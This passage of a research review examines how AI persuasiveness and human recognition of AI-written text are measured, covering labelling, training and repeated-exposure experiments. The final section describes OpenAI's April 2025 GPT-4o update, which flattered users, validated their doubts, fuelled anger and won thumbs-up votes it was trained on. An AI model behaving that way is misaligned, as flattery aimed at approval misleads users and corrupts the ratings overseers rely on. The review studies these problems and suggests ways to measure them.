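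This limits comparisons between the two projects. In 2025, models instructed to rely on information moved people by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the first two experiments of the 2026 project, where AI used the same strategy, the figure was about 14 points. Newer models may well be part of the reason, but the issues were also different, the conversations lasted longer (a median of 14 minutes, compared with an average of 9), and the participants had more experience of such chats. The increase could therefore be larger or smaller than the models' actual improvement.

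A comparison within the 2026 project has the same problem. AI's effect in the third experiment works out to 12.8 pp (the canvassers' 6.9 pp plus AI's lead of 5.9 pp), slightly below the 14 pp of the first two. The set of models had also changed, eventually including Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't exist when the project began. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments, so there may be nothing to explain. The similar scores would also be consistent with stronger models being tested on more resistant participants.

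Human persuaders are a reliable baseline for measuring that resistance only if their own performance stays constant. It could change, because debaters receive coaching and canvassers may learn what works in text. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that human persuaders became less effective over a run of conversations, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation for AI's lead. A different group of canvassers might still perform better or worse a year later.

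The data from the 2026 project are public, so other researchers can estimate how AI's effect, compared with the neutral chat, changes from one session to the next. They would need to follow the same people across several sessions, because comparing all first sessions with all fifth sessions would confuse the effect of practice with differences between people who return and people who don't. They would also need to separate the effect of session number from the effects of the date and the AI model. Testing one fixed version of a model in the same week on these returning participants and on newly registered Prolific members would show more directly how much a fresh pool changes the effect.

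## Learning to recognise AI-written text

Participants also get practice at reading AI text outside experiments, at work, in search results and on social media, and some may learn to recognise it. The UK AI Security Institute didn't tell participants in its 2026 project whether their partner was a human or an AI, but later participants might guess correctly more often. Readers who recognise AI text might also rate a flattering answer differently. It isn't clear that readers as a group are getting better at recognising it, since some studies find almost perfect accuracy and others find accuracy barely above chance.

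### Near-perfect and near-random readers

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and AI models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers had no training and never found out which of their answers were wrong.

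GPT-4o wrote 30 of the first 60 articles. Four people who never used language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles but also labelled about 52% of the human articles as AI, so they did little better than guessing. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled only 3% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

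This result depends on how the researchers found the five readers. They first tested people of varied backgrounds, and one, who edited AI text every day, scored almost perfectly. They then recruited four similar people, who all did well on the same articles. Those scores make it unlikely that the first was a fluke, but they don't show how well a typical frequent user would do. People who write that much may also have been unusually careful readers before chatbots existed.

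*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) tested a larger and less selected group of 254 native Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage and GPT-4o the other in the same style, and the participant had to pick the human one. Some participants, chosen at random, were told the correct answer after each pair. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. The fitted trend implies that their accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 75% during the session, while the other group didn't improve.

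Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting a false belief that human writing is easier to read. Among participants without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage more readable, compared with 3.4 times as high among those with feedback. Participants without feedback were also less accurate when they felt more confident, a pattern that disappeared in the feedback group.

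In the feedback group, how often people used AI didn't significantly predict their accuracy. This may not contradict Russell and colleagues, because the 95% interval includes a more than threefold difference in the odds of a correct answer between people at opposite ends of the eight-point scale. Feedback may also have helped infrequent users catch up.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people on news texts written by humans and six language models. Participants rated the texts on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and their average scores for the two kinds of text didn't differ significantly. However, about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments had the same mix, only about 46 concerned human texts, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart.

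Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. It is hard to know how much to trust this curve. Loth and colleagues state that everyone judged at least five texts, which would mean at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the number they report. They also give a median of 12 texts per person. If that median is right, the later part of the curve comes only from people who chose to continue, and they may have been better at the task from the start.

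Other studies found almost no learning within a session. In *TURING* (2026), Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues showed 500 texts to 214 people, who were right about 59% of the time. The researchers describe the learning effect of 0.1–0.2% as practically negligible. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges tried to pick the human document from a pair, and their choices followed virtually the same pattern in the first and last thirds of a session.

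Reading AI text may therefore teach people little unless they know that it is AI text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% after brief exposure and self-training. People who edit chatbot drafts every day know where the drafts came from, so in effect they get thousands of labelled examples, whereas people who read the same text on a website usually don't find out its source. This would reconcile the results for Russell and colleagues' experts with those of the Czech experiment, though neither study tested it.

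### What explains the disagreement

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tried to find the upper limit of people's ability to recognise AI-written text. Their 19 readers were native speakers of the languages they judged and had all worked with language models, mostly as students or researchers. They averaged 87.6% accuracy.

| Study | Readers | Texts | Correct |
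|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users of AI for writing | English articles, GPT-4o | 95% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people who didn't use AI for writing | The same articles | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 people with expertise in language models | 16 collections in 9 languages | 87.6% |
| *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* | Czech speakers, with feedback | Pairs of short passages, GPT-4o | 65.1% |
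| *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* | Czech speakers, without feedback | The same kind of pairs | 55.4% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | 500 texts in 10 genres | About 59% |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 people | News texts, six models | No reliable discrimination |

These studies measure experience differently. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening would count as a frequent user in the Czech study, but not in the study by Russell and colleagues. Loth and colleagues measured a third kind of experience, self-reported familiarity with fake news, which had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy. The highest scores come from people whom researchers chose because they were likely to do well, so those scores show what some readers can do, not how well a pool of crowdworkers performs.

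The type of text also affects accuracy. In the study by Wang and colleagues, experts were 100% accurate on some news collections but 50% accurate on Arabic tweets and 51% on Vietnamese Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues also list an earlier experiment by Chein and colleagues, in which 203 Prolific members judged texts by GPT-3.5 and were right 57% of the time about news and 78% about social media comments. Whether the content is true may matter as well. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised AI texts as AI 58.6% of the time when the content was fake and 44.6% when it was legitimate.

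Newer models aren't always harder to spot. One Italian reader in the study by Wang and colleagues scored 88% on news by a small Italian model and 100% on news by GPT-4o. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to research articles. Claude wrote the AI versions.

Finally, all these readers knew that some of the texts might be AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 recent studies, describes one in which 21 women talked to either an AI or a human experimenter. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when they had been warned about the AI and 52% when they hadn't. The study is tiny, but it resembles a persuasion experiment more closely than the others do.

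### Suspicion and false accusations

Readers correctly identify more AI texts both when they learn to recognise AI writing and when they merely become more suspicious. But readers who are merely more suspicious also mistake more human texts for AI.

When most of the texts in a test are AI-written, readers can improve their scores by calling more texts AI, without getting better at telling the two kinds apart. Suppose a reader calls 50% of texts AI at first and 70% later, regardless of who wrote them. The reader's accuracy stays at 50% if half the texts are AI, but rises from 50% to about 69% if 98% of them are. This could explain some of the early improvement that Loth and colleagues found. Their participants did increasingly label texts "fake" late in the session, although that was a separate question from who had written them.

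There is no clear sign that readers have shifted over the years from assuming a text is human-written to suspecting AI. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites a study of GPT-3 in which people labelled 40% of the AI texts and 46% of the human texts as AI-written, so they leaned towards assuming a human author. Participants in the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues (2026) still leaned slightly that way.

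But false alarms can be common. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged 30 texts that people had written without AI. They labelled 13 as AI writing and 12 as a mixture of human and AI writing. Detection software also makes this mistake. According to the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*, a 2023 Stanford study found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers, though later research is more mixed.

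Experiments that ask people whether a text was written by a human or an AI can't show how often they would wonder about this unprompted. Zhu and Molnar tested this with personal messages and describe the study in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* (Katie Couric Media). Readers who knew a message was AI-generated thought the sender lazy and insincere. Readers who were told nothing about its origin were as positive about the sender as those who were told a human had written it.

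Book buyers sometimes suggest, unprompted, that AI wrote a book. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and 4.4% passed the threshold. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, including 5.7% for gardening.

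Some of these reviewers probably recognised AI text. Several people independently accused the same book of being AI-written and gave specific evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who didn't seem to exist, though a reader can notice an invented author without recognising AI prose. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Part of the sample was published before 2023, and an accusation against a book older than ChatGPT would almost certainly be false.

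Nobody knows which of the newer books AI wrote, so the reviews can't show how often accusations are false. Suspicion is also less common among all readers than in these reviews, because Dibia selected critical reviews and oversampled the harshest. He collected them within about a week in early 2026, so they don't show whether suspicion is growing. He suggests repeating the study to find out.

Raters' loose use of the label "AI-generated" could affect ratings of AI answers as much as real skill at recognising AI text. A rater who dislikes a tidy, complimentary style because it "sounds like AI" may also mark down a human answer in that style. If this habit spreads through a pool of raters, scores for the style will fall even if nobody has become better at telling AI text from human text.

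### Cues that stop working

Readers learn to recognise AI-written text by cues that a new model may not produce. For example, Russell and colleagues found an "Emily" or a "Sarah" in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a pattern one of their experts had noticed. OpenAI's o1-Pro, which came out during the experiments, tended to use the names of real people instead.

Another expert did much worse with the new model, o1-Pro. This reader had identified 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude's, but only 17% of o1-Pro's. The new model often used contractions and slang, which the reader took as signs of a human author. When Russell and colleagues then told o1-Pro to avoid a list of known AI habits, the reader identified none of its articles.

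The other four experts did about as well on both models, averaging 94% for GPT-4o and 95% for o1-Pro, partly because they relied on several cues at once. Among correct explanations of AI articles, the share that mentioned vocabulary fell from about 70% for GPT-4o to 57% for o1-Pro, and to 42% when the model had instructions to evade detection. The experts made up for this with other clues, such as human journalists repeating "says" where an AI uses synonyms. The skill can therefore become outdated, but this happens faster for someone who depends on one or two habits of a particular model.

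Vocabulary can also lead readers to mistake human writing for AI writing. When experts wrongly judged a human-written article to be AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the article contained a word like "delve" or "crucial".

Developers can remove cues without intending to deceive anyone. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI prose from ordinary prompts with prose from models given further training on books. A detection program flagged 97% of the prose from ordinary prompts and 3% of the prose from the further-trained models. With ordinary prompts, readers with postgraduate training in writing tended to dislike text that the program could detect, and clichés explained about 16% of this dislike. After the further training, clichés explained almost none of it. College-educated general readers didn't penalize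 detectable text in either case.

Language models can misjudge whether a text is AI-written. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write short German chat messages, then asked them and two other models who had written each message. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14% of its own. In further tests, smaller open models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. One hypothesis is that language models rely on an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but their errors are not evidence that human readers have the same problem. In a separate experiment, people distinguished the same chat messages fairly well. Their ratings would put a randomly chosen AI message and a randomly chosen human message in the right order about 82% of the time.

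### No repeated test with the same texts

Ramos concludes that human accuracy has not meaningfully improved over time, or at least not fast enough to keep up with more realistic AI. Readers may have learned nothing, or they may have learned a good deal while the texts became harder to recognise.

The review can't distinguish between them, because its studies used different readers and different texts. Its summary also slightly understates how well people recognise AI-written text. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of readers, and by that measure only two of 24 results on text were clearly above chance. One study had too few readers to pass this test, even though its two readers identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

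No published study seems to have given the same texts to comparable readers in different years. Cooper and Yamagishi replayed old recordings of synthetic speech to new listeners, but asked about its quality, not whether the voice was human. Several of these studies of AI text have released their texts and their readers' answers, so the materials for a repeat already exist.

Having current readers judge old texts as well as new ones would help separate changes in readers from changes in the texts. Suppose readers in 2023 were right about 58% of texts from that year, and readers in 2026 are right about 58% of texts from 2026. If the 2026 readers also scored 58% on the 2023 texts, neither the readers nor the difficulty would seem to have changed. If they scored 75%, readers would have learned to spot the old models while new models became harder to spot. Both tests would also need human-written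 texts, to check that a higher score didn't come only from readers calling more texts AI-written.

Without measuring it, a developer shouldn't assume that its participant pool's ability to recognise AI-written text has risen or stayed the same. In each round of testing, the developer could ask a separate sample from the same pool to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each text in a saved set. Using a separate sample avoids putting the main study's participants on their guard.

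The cues that identify AI text change as models change, which also complicates using an old model as a fixed reference. Readers may have had years to learn the old model's style, while the new model's is still unfamiliar. If recognising AI text makes people less receptive, a concurrent comparison would correctly show that the new model is more persuasive today, but part of its lead could disappear once readers learn its style too.

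## Whether suspicion of AI makes people harder to persuade

People who recognise an AI's writing may also resist its arguments. If they do, growing suspicion could hide an improvement in a new model's persuasiveness. Researchers can test this by showing all participants the same message and varying only who they are told wrote it.

### Naming the author of a message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, with 1,601 Americans recruited from Prolific on 1 and 2 July 2024. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message by GPT-4o in favour of it, and rated their support again. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Participants were randomly assigned to be told that an "expert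 AI model" wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about its author.

Most participants who saw a label saying who wrote the message believed it (92.0% across the two labeled groups). In the AI group, 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, and in the human-expert group, 89.3% thought a person had. Among participants who saw no label, 39% guessed a human author, 31% guessed an AI, and the rest were unsure.

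Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points. Every group read a message, so some of that rise could have another cause, but comparing the labels is still fair. Support rose 1.04 points less among people who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human-expert label (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more), and 0.11 points more than among those who saw no label (from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

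This result puts a rough limit on how much suspicion could matter. The AI label raised the share of people who believed in an AI author from 31% to 94.6%, about 64 percentage points. If that belief made each person move *d* points less, the label would lower the average by 0.64 × *d*. The interval allows a loss of up to 1.73 points, so *d* could be as large as 2.7 points, more than a quarter of the total rise. Even with *d* at 2.7, the average effect would fall by only about 0.8 points if the share of unlabelled readers who suspect an AI grew from 31% to 60% over a few years. The calculation assumes that the label works only through belief about the author, and that future readers who suspect an AI will react as these readers did.

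Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label. The AI label's disadvantage against the human-expert label grew to 1.82 points, and its interval only just included zero (−3.74 to +0.10). This result deserves less weight because the people excluded, 57 from the human-expert group and 29 from the AI group, may not have been typical. Someone who found the message weak might have refused to believe that an expert wrote it. Removing such people would make the human-expert label look more effective than it was.

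Age was the only one of five characteristics that seemed to affect how participants responded to the labels. Older participants reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points. Party, education, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI tools made no clear difference. The result for experience is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people more resistant, although a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

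Participants in the experiment had little reason to be suspicious. The label described the AI as an expert, the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and the arguments relied on evidence. A label that said only "AI-generated" might reduce the persuasiveness of an emotional appeal more.

Several other studies found a penalty for AI authorship, but many of them measured people's opinions of the message instead of whether it changed their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people thought an AI adviser was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers distrusted headlines with that label even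 when they were true or a human had written them. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their attitudes.

Images are a clearer exception. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible reason for the difference is that a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, so learning that an AI made the picture removes most of its value as evidence, whereas an argument for importing cheaper drugs can be just as good whoever wrote it.

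### Guessing the author

In studies of persuasion through conversation, researchers often don't tell participants whether the persuader is a human or an AI, and ask them afterwards which they think it was. Salvi and colleagues did this in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), where people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's position than those who believed it was human. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if suspicion of AI made people harder to persuade.

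People's guesses about whether they talked to an AI can't show that suspicion affects persuasion as reliably as randomly assigned labels can show the effect of a label. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the label, whereas people base their guesses on the conversation, and whatever gave the AI away may also have made it persuasive. Suppose an AI writes long, factual messages in half of its conversations, which move people by 15 points and lead 90% of them to guess that it is an AI. In the other half it writes short messages, which move people by 5 points and lead 50% to guess correctly. People who guess "AI" will move by an average of 11.4 points and people who guess "human" by 6.7, even though nobody's guess affected their opinion.

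Whether people were persuaded can also affect whether they guess that they were debating an AI. Someone who has just changed their mind may find it easier to believe that they lost to a machine, while someone who found the arguments hollow may decide that only a machine could have produced them. These reactions would bias the comparison in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether the guess makes AI look more or less persuasive than it is.

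Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked the same question in the last of four experiments. Participants discussed reasoning puzzles with an unnamed adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. By the end, 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 knew it was an AI. GPT-5 persuaded 69% of them in the final conversation and 89% of those who thought it was human, but the second group had only nine people and the difference was not significant. Participants with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time, and the adviser was equally persuasive whichever they guessed.

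The experiment shows that people can recognize an adviser as an AI and still be persuaded by it. In the first conversation, when participants disagreed with their adviser, GPT-5 changed 83% of their answers and human advisers changed 50%. Any resistance that came from knowing or suspecting that the adviser was an AI was too small to cancel GPT-5's advantage.

*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a study on the other side, in which Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell further among people who thought they were talking to a human. If participants were left to guess whether they were talking to a human, the result has the same weakness as Salvi and colleagues'. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study by Boissin and colleagues, also of conversations about conspiracy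 theories, in which labels made no significant difference.

### Fifteen minutes of training

People can nevertheless become harder for an AI to persuade, and this may not take long. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player predicts the next word, imitates example answers, and chooses between two answers as a model does when it learns from human preferences. Some of the material is about persuasion. For example, players write messages that encourage weight loss and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

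Fan and colleagues recruited Americans from Prolific in December 2025 and analysed data from 274 of them. About half played the game, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then met a GPT-4o agent in one of three situations:

- **Charity:** the agent asked for a donation to Save the Children.
- **Solicitation:** the agent tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause.
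- **Hotel:** the agent helped with a booking and gave certain hotels prominence as "Featured".

Success meant that the person agreed to pay or chose the promoted hotel. The game reduced the odds of success by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.99), but the share of people persuaded falls by less than that. In the solicitation task, the agent succeeded with 32.4% of the people who had watched the video. An odds ratio of 0.58 would reduce this to about 22%, and the interval corresponds to a range of 14% to 32%. The evidence for an effect is therefore fairly weak, and its size is very uncertain. Participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

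Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did (55.2 against 51.4, on a scale with a maximum of 70), but this explained essentially none of their resistance to the AI. Fan and colleagues tested the link with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate change. People with higher literacy scores were no less likely to give in (β = −0.04, *p* = 0.72).

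Trust in AI didn't explain the effect either. It fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, perhaps because the video also covered AI's limitations, yet the agent succeeded less often with the players. A person's level of trust also didn't predict whether the agent would succeed. But because trust fell in both groups, the experiment can't show what would have happened if it had fallen in only one.

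The game may have taught people to notice persuasion, a skill the literacy questionnaire would barely measure. It may also have shown players what the researchers hoped to find, and some may have resisted the agent for that reason. In the hotel task, players rated the agent as more persuasive than the video group did, but it persuaded fewer of them. Asking people how persuasive the agent seemed would therefore have given the wrong answer about which group it persuaded more.

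If the effect is real and lasting, familiarity with persuasive AI could make a participant pool harder to persuade. Suppose 30% of the pool had learned as much as the players did, and the success rate among them fell from 32.4% to 22%. The overall rate would drop by about 3 percentage points, or a tenth of its original value. Fan and colleagues measured persuasion directly after the game, so nobody knows whether the resistance would last until a participant's next study. Ordinary chatbot use may not have the same effect, because ordinary users don't spend a quarter of an hour learning how the arguments are made.

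### Several conversations with the same AI

Jones and colleagues examined what people learn from experience with an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with the AI, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. In the first four conversations, the AI was right every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the final conversation, in which the AI always disagreed with the participant, to measure how much influence it still had.

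In some experiments, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who adopted the AI's answer in the final conversation.

| Experiment | Saw correct answers | Confidence beforehand | AI had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
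| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

People who saw the correct answers relied less on an AI that had misled them. When people didn't see the answers, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as much as one that had always been right. In the third experiment, the AI that had been wrong was slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant.

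Over the first four conversations, the success rate in the first experiment fell from 56% to 35% for the AI that was always wrong and from 77% to 54% for the half-right AI. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, success didn't change systematically in any group, so repeated exposure alone did not make people resistant.

Comparing only the first and last conversations can be misleading because participants were surer of their answers to some questions than others. In the first experiment, the always-wrong AI's success rate fell to 35%, then rose to 61% in the final conversation because the participant had been unsure about that question. The comparison would miss this decline. In the third experiment, the last question was the one participants had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made the AI look weaker at the end.

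Only the fourth experiment used questions of similar confidence throughout. In that experiment, GPT-5's success rate went from 83% to 90% after a perfect record, not a significant change, and dropped from 74% to 55% for the half-right version. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. A perfect record might still help, since a stricter comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%, but that result depended on the choice of baseline.

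The AI can also change during a session. GPT-4.5, the adviser in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up and admitted that the participant was right. Across all the AI conversations, this happened in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. Some of the increase came from the third experiment's final questions, where the AI had to argue against people who were confident and correct. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. When an AI gave up, its success rate on questions where the participant disagreed fell from 71% to 8%. A researcher who looked only at the success rate could therefore mistake the AI giving up more often for participants becoming harder to persuade.

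Jones and colleagues recognized that pool drift could have affected their first two experiments, which took place at different times. The students in the second might have differed in motivation or in their attitudes to AI. In the third experiment, they randomly chose which participants would see the correct answers, and the gap reappeared. The fourth used paid Prolific members instead of students, and GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so comparing its results with the earlier ones can't establish a trend over time.

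These were short conversations about puzzles within a single session. Political questions rarely have an answer that a researcher can reveal afterwards, so participants in persuasion studies probably get little of the feedback that reduced trust here. Debriefings may be an exception. Jones and colleagues finished by giving participants all the correct answers and telling them that the AI had been instructed to argue for some false ones. A Prolific member who has read a few such debriefings has better grounds for suspicion than someone who has only had a few conversations, but the experiments ended there and don't show whether the debriefing made anyone more careful the next time.

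### Four weeks of conversations in Italy

A longer study is Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues' *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations between 770 Italian adults and four language models in spring 2025. Once a week for four weeks, each person talked to the same model about either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation, keeping the same subject throughout. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

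In Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, most participants' convictions stayed close to where they had started, and people with strong convictions rarely lost them. Reports of changed opinions varied more, so some people felt influenced without becoming less sure of their original arguments. People also tended to give similar ratings from one week to the next, with no sign of a sudden drop in the AI's influence.

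This stability is poor evidence about persuadability. There was no control group, and the models' hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and keep to the subject, not to win people over to a particular side. A person who cared about climate change might have spent four weeks with an AI that agreed with them on all but a few details, in which case their conviction would stay high however persuadable they were.

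The people who remained may also have been unusually patient with AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 (29% of those registered) passed the quality checks. If people who disliked or distrusted the AI were more likely to leave, growing suspicion would show up as dropout instead of lower scores. The public data cover only those 770 people, so they can't show whether people who left early had reported less trust or less influence than those who stayed.

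### Arguments that people have already heard

A fall in persuasive effects over several years wouldn't prove that people had become suspicious, because they might have heard the arguments before. Political scientists call this *pretreatment*, and James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined how it affects communication experiments in a 2012 paper. An experiment measures only the change in opinion that its own message adds. If someone read the same case for drug imports in a newspaper last month, much of the change may already have happened.

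Suppose an argument moves people by 10 points the first time they hear it and by 2 points the next time. If 10% of participants already know the argument, the average effect is 9.2 points (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2). If 60% know it three years later, the average effect is 5.2 points, a fall of 43%, even though nobody trusts the source any less and people new to the argument would respond as before. A control group wouldn't reveal the reason for this or any other fall in persuadability.

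Returning participants, such as those in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, may have met an argument in an earlier study. But pretreatment can also happen to people who have never taken part in research. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that got little public attention because people with weak opinions are easier to persuade. If one of those policies became a national controversy, repeating the experiment with the same four messages would probably show a smaller effect. Chatbots may add to the problem by giving similar arguments to everyone who asks about a subject.

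Starting attitudes offer only a partial check, because people may return to their old rating while still remembering the argument. A better check is to vary both the familiarity of the argument and the identity of the persuader, since the explanations predict different patterns:

| Cause of the decline | Familiar argument from an AI | New argument from an AI | New argument from a human |
|---|---|---|---|
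| Pretreatment | Weaker | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Suspicion of AI | Weaker | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Less attention or more resistance to all persuasion | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

The causes can occur together. Suspicion may also affect human persuaders if participants mistake them for AI, as about half did in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues.

### Trust in surveys and persuasion in experiments

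Surveys can track public attitudes to AI for years at little cost, but they can't replace repeated persuasion experiments, because a survey of trust doesn't measure how far people change their views when an AI argues with them. Surveys do show that exposure to AI has grown quickly. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Sidoti and McClain in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. But that figure doesn't measure whether the experience made those people more trusting or less.

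The link between trust and persuasion depends on how researchers measure persuasion. In the Italian study, people with more trust in language models reported that the conversations had changed their opinions more. Trusting people may be more willing to say they were influenced, and Carrillo and colleagues warn against reading these reports as lasting change in belief. Fan and colleagues recorded what people chose to do and found that trust did not significantly predict their choices.

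Their estimates also suggest how much a survey trend in trust might affect persuasion. In the analysis that adjusted for the three situations, each extra point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with 1.18 times the odds of the agent succeeding (95% interval 0.94 to 1.48). If the relationship were causal, a half-point fall in average trust would lower a success rate of 32.4% to about 31%. Using the top of the interval, the rate would fall to about 28%, and using the bottom, it would rise slightly. A clear fall in trust could therefore change persuasion too little for most experiments to detect.

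Surveys and persuasion tests may also measure different things. Someone can tell a pollster that they distrust AI because they fear for their job or dislike the companies that make it, and still accept a clear explanation of a policy from an AI. National surveys also describe a whole population, while most persuasion tests draw on crowdworkers, who Gallegos and colleagues think are relatively familiar with AI text. Suspicion could therefore rise in one group without rising in the other.

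Gallegos and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment as people learn more about what AI can do. If the AI-labelled messages became less persuasive relative to the human-labelled ones in a repeat with the same messages and labels, suspicion of AI would be a likely cause. If all the messages became less persuasive by the same amount, familiar arguments or less attentive participants would be a better explanation, even if a survey showed that trust in AI had fallen over the same years.

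## GPT-4o's 2025 update: what testers and users were asked to judge

People's ratings also depend on what researchers ask them to judge. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who had tried the update before the rollout liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

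OpenAI described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### What each test recorded

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then tested these on a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which gives different versions of a product to different people at the same time. Employees called the winning version HH.

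| Test | What it recorded | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on saved tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two answers, and how people used ChatGPT | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
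| Expert testers | Their impressions after long conversations | Some thought it felt slightly off |

Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that it asked the test users whether answers were too flattering. OpenAI acknowledges that its release process had no test for sycophancy and that the A/B test lacked the right measures to detect it. The company had already given its staff guidance against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave.

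Pool drift can't easily explain HH's success, because an A/B test compares models over the same period. But a thumbs-up doesn't record why the user gave it. A user may have liked an answer's accuracy or its praise, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals used to train the update, so the A/B test partly measured whether the model had learned to win the kind of approval it was trained to win.

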